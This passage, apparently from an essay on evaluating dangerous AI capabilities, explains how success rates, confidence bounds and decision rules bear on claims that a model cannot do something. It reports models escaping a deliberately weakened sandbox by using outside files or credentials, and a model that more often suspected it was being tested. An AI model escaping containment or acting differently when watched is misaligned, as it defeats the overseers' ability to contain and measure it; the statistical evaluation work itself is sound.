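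An average success rate is much more useful for disproving an inability claim than for supporting one. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert tasks in AISI's April tests, so it must have succeeded at least that often on at least one of those tasks.

The time horizon is another summary that can mislead. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model may still complete longer tasks less often, and a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try 100 times. A horizon at 80% reliability provides very little evidence about which tasks the model can complete 1% of the time.

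AISI keeps the token limit low to compare models over time, and says this understates what they can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt.

### Shares of tasks solved

Other evaluations report the share of tasks a model solved. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, a more recent model, on 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. The model rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It missed about 190. The share alone isn't enough to tell how hard those are for the model. As with Cooling Tower, bounding any one of them requires knowing how many times the model attempted it.

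A low success rate can also include many successes. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is still more than 50 scenarios for Mythos 5.2, enough to disprove a claim that it cannot do this. Because Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 at most other tasks, the decline probably reflects a lower tendency to escape rather than a lower ability.

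In one version of their paper on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Rodriguez and colleagues conclude, partly from overall success rates, that the model could not carry out an attack from beginning to end. It had succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%) and solved 12 of the 50 challenges, but none of the 12 hard ones. If they divided the attempts evenly, each challenge had about 25, so the model's success rate on any one hard challenge could still have been 11.3%. Another version of the paper counts 11 solved challenges, including a hard one. The overall share hardly differs between the versions, but only the first is consistent with a claim that the model could not solve any hard challenge.

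### Choosing a decision rule

These statistics lead to different decisions about the same model. The next table applies four hypothetical rules to a suite of 50 tasks with ten attempts each.

| The developer certifies the model if | One task solved 3 times in 10 | One task solved every time | No successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average success rate is below 5% | certified | certified | certified |
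| the model solves fewer than 10% of the tasks | certified | certified | certified |
| the model solves no task | not certified | not certified | certified |
| every task's 95% upper bound is at most 1% | not certified | not certified | not certified |

A model that completes one dangerous task every time can still pass the rules based on the average and on the share of tasks. Refusing to certify after any success avoids this mistake but is less reliable with fewer attempts. A model with a 20% success rate on one task and zero on the others would pass 11% of the time with ten attempts per task and 33% with five. Only the rule based on upper bounds requires more evidence before certification.

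AISI takes Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones as evidence that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. One success is enough to support that conclusion. AISI did not infer an inability from the model's failure on Cooling Tower, and it was right to treat success and failure differently.

Anthropic uses an aggregate measure for AI research, with one threshold being whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own AI development. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. An aggregate makes sense here because the concern is total progress, to which many small contributions add up, but its uncertainty still matters. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 system card by the blogger thezvi, cites an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval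 from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeats of the calculation with refitted data, the result was 2 or higher.

A developer who certified a model only if the upper bound was below the threshold could not have certified Mythos 5.2. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not doubled the pace. The day after the release, Anthropic announced in an investor filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. In thezvi's view, the current model had already met it. The interval supports only the weaker conclusion that the evidence did not rule out a doubling.

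For biological weapons, Anthropic uses an argument closer to a bottleneck argument. Its CB-2 threshold is about whether a model can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. According to the Opus 5.5 card, the model had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. If every route to a new weapon requires the missing skills, this argument is better than one based on a low average score across many biology questions.

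Such an argument still needs enough attempts. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, 16 experts used the model to work on each of two scenarios, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Even if all 32 experts had written separate reports, the chance of a report scoring higher could be as high as 8.9%. They worked in teams, so there were fewer reports and the bound is weaker. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model fell short of CB-2, but complains that nobody has said what score would have crossed the threshold. The complaint seems fair, because nobody can calculate the risk of false certification without that score.

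A developer can also decline to make an inability claim. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Google's newest model against thresholds for several kinds of harm, and thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that the summary cannot rule out some of them. This conclusion is appropriate when the upper bound on a model's ability is above the threshold, even if no test has shown that the model has the dangerous ability.

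### Why the highest observed rate misleads

A developer who accepts that the highest success rate matters may simply report the highest rate it observed. This number tends to be too high. Suppose the true success rate is 1% on all 50 tasks and evaluators make 20 attempts at each. A given task shows two or more successes 1.7% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the 50 shows an observed rate of 10% or more is

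1 − 0.983^50 = 57%.

The highest observed rate in this suite would average about 8%, eight times the true rate, because taking the maximum over many tasks selects those with lucky results. On average, the highest observed rate is never below p_max. It is always at least as high as the observed rate on the task with the highest true success rate, and that task's observed rate equals p_max on average.

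A single evaluation can still greatly underestimate a model's highest success rate on any task. If the model's true success rate is 5% on one task and zero on the others, it fails all 20 attempts at that task 36% of the time (0.95^20), and the highest observed rate is zero. With five attempts per task, this happens 77% of the time.

Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate and evaluators raise an alarm whenever the observed rate on any task is 10% or more. They would raise a false alarm 57% of the time for a model with a true success rate of 1% on every task. They would also fail, 74% of the time, to flag a model with a true rate of 5% on one task. Reducing both errors requires more attempts.

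Using upper confidence bounds helps evaluators avoid mistaking luck for evidence of safety. The 95% upper bound is 28% for two successes in 20 attempts and 13.9% for none. In both examples, the bound is at least as high as the true rate.

To claim that the highest success rate is below 5%, evaluators have to retest more than the task with the highest observed rate. If they make 100 new attempts at that task and see one success, its upper bound falls to 4.7%. But in the suite at 1%, about eight other tasks will typically have one success in 20 attempts, each with an upper bound of 21.6%. The evaluators have to retest those too, and then the tasks with no successes.

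### Wording a claim to match the evidence

Developers often word their conclusions cautiously without saying how strong the evidence is. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 reports "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic holds its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Both phrases are more careful than saying the model cannot do something, but readers also need to know how much testing the developer did, since it could find no indication of an ability after ten attempts or 10,000.

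When AISI explains its time horizons, it states the model, token limit, success rate and task length, and adds that the estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in its suite. An inability claim needs the same details, along with the number of attempts, the threshold and the confidence level.

A claim that a model lacks a capability should also include a statement that the model was trying. This may become harder to establish, since Help Net Security reports that, compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

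The results for Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones could support a claim with a threshold of 30%, provided the developer had chosen that threshold before the test. Nine straight failures would have been enough. A threshold of 10% would have required 29. The claim might read:

> We tested Claude Opus 4.6 on one task, a 32-step simulated network attack called The Last Ones. The model started with access to an undefended network and could use up to 100 million tokens per run in AISI's test setup. It did not finish the attack in any of ten runs. If the runs were independent and the model was trying, we can say with 95% confidence that its completion rate in this setup is at most 25.9%, below our threshold of 30%. We have not bounded its success rate with a larger budget, better tools, further training or human help, nor have we bounded it on other networks or on attacks that require only some of the 32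 steps.
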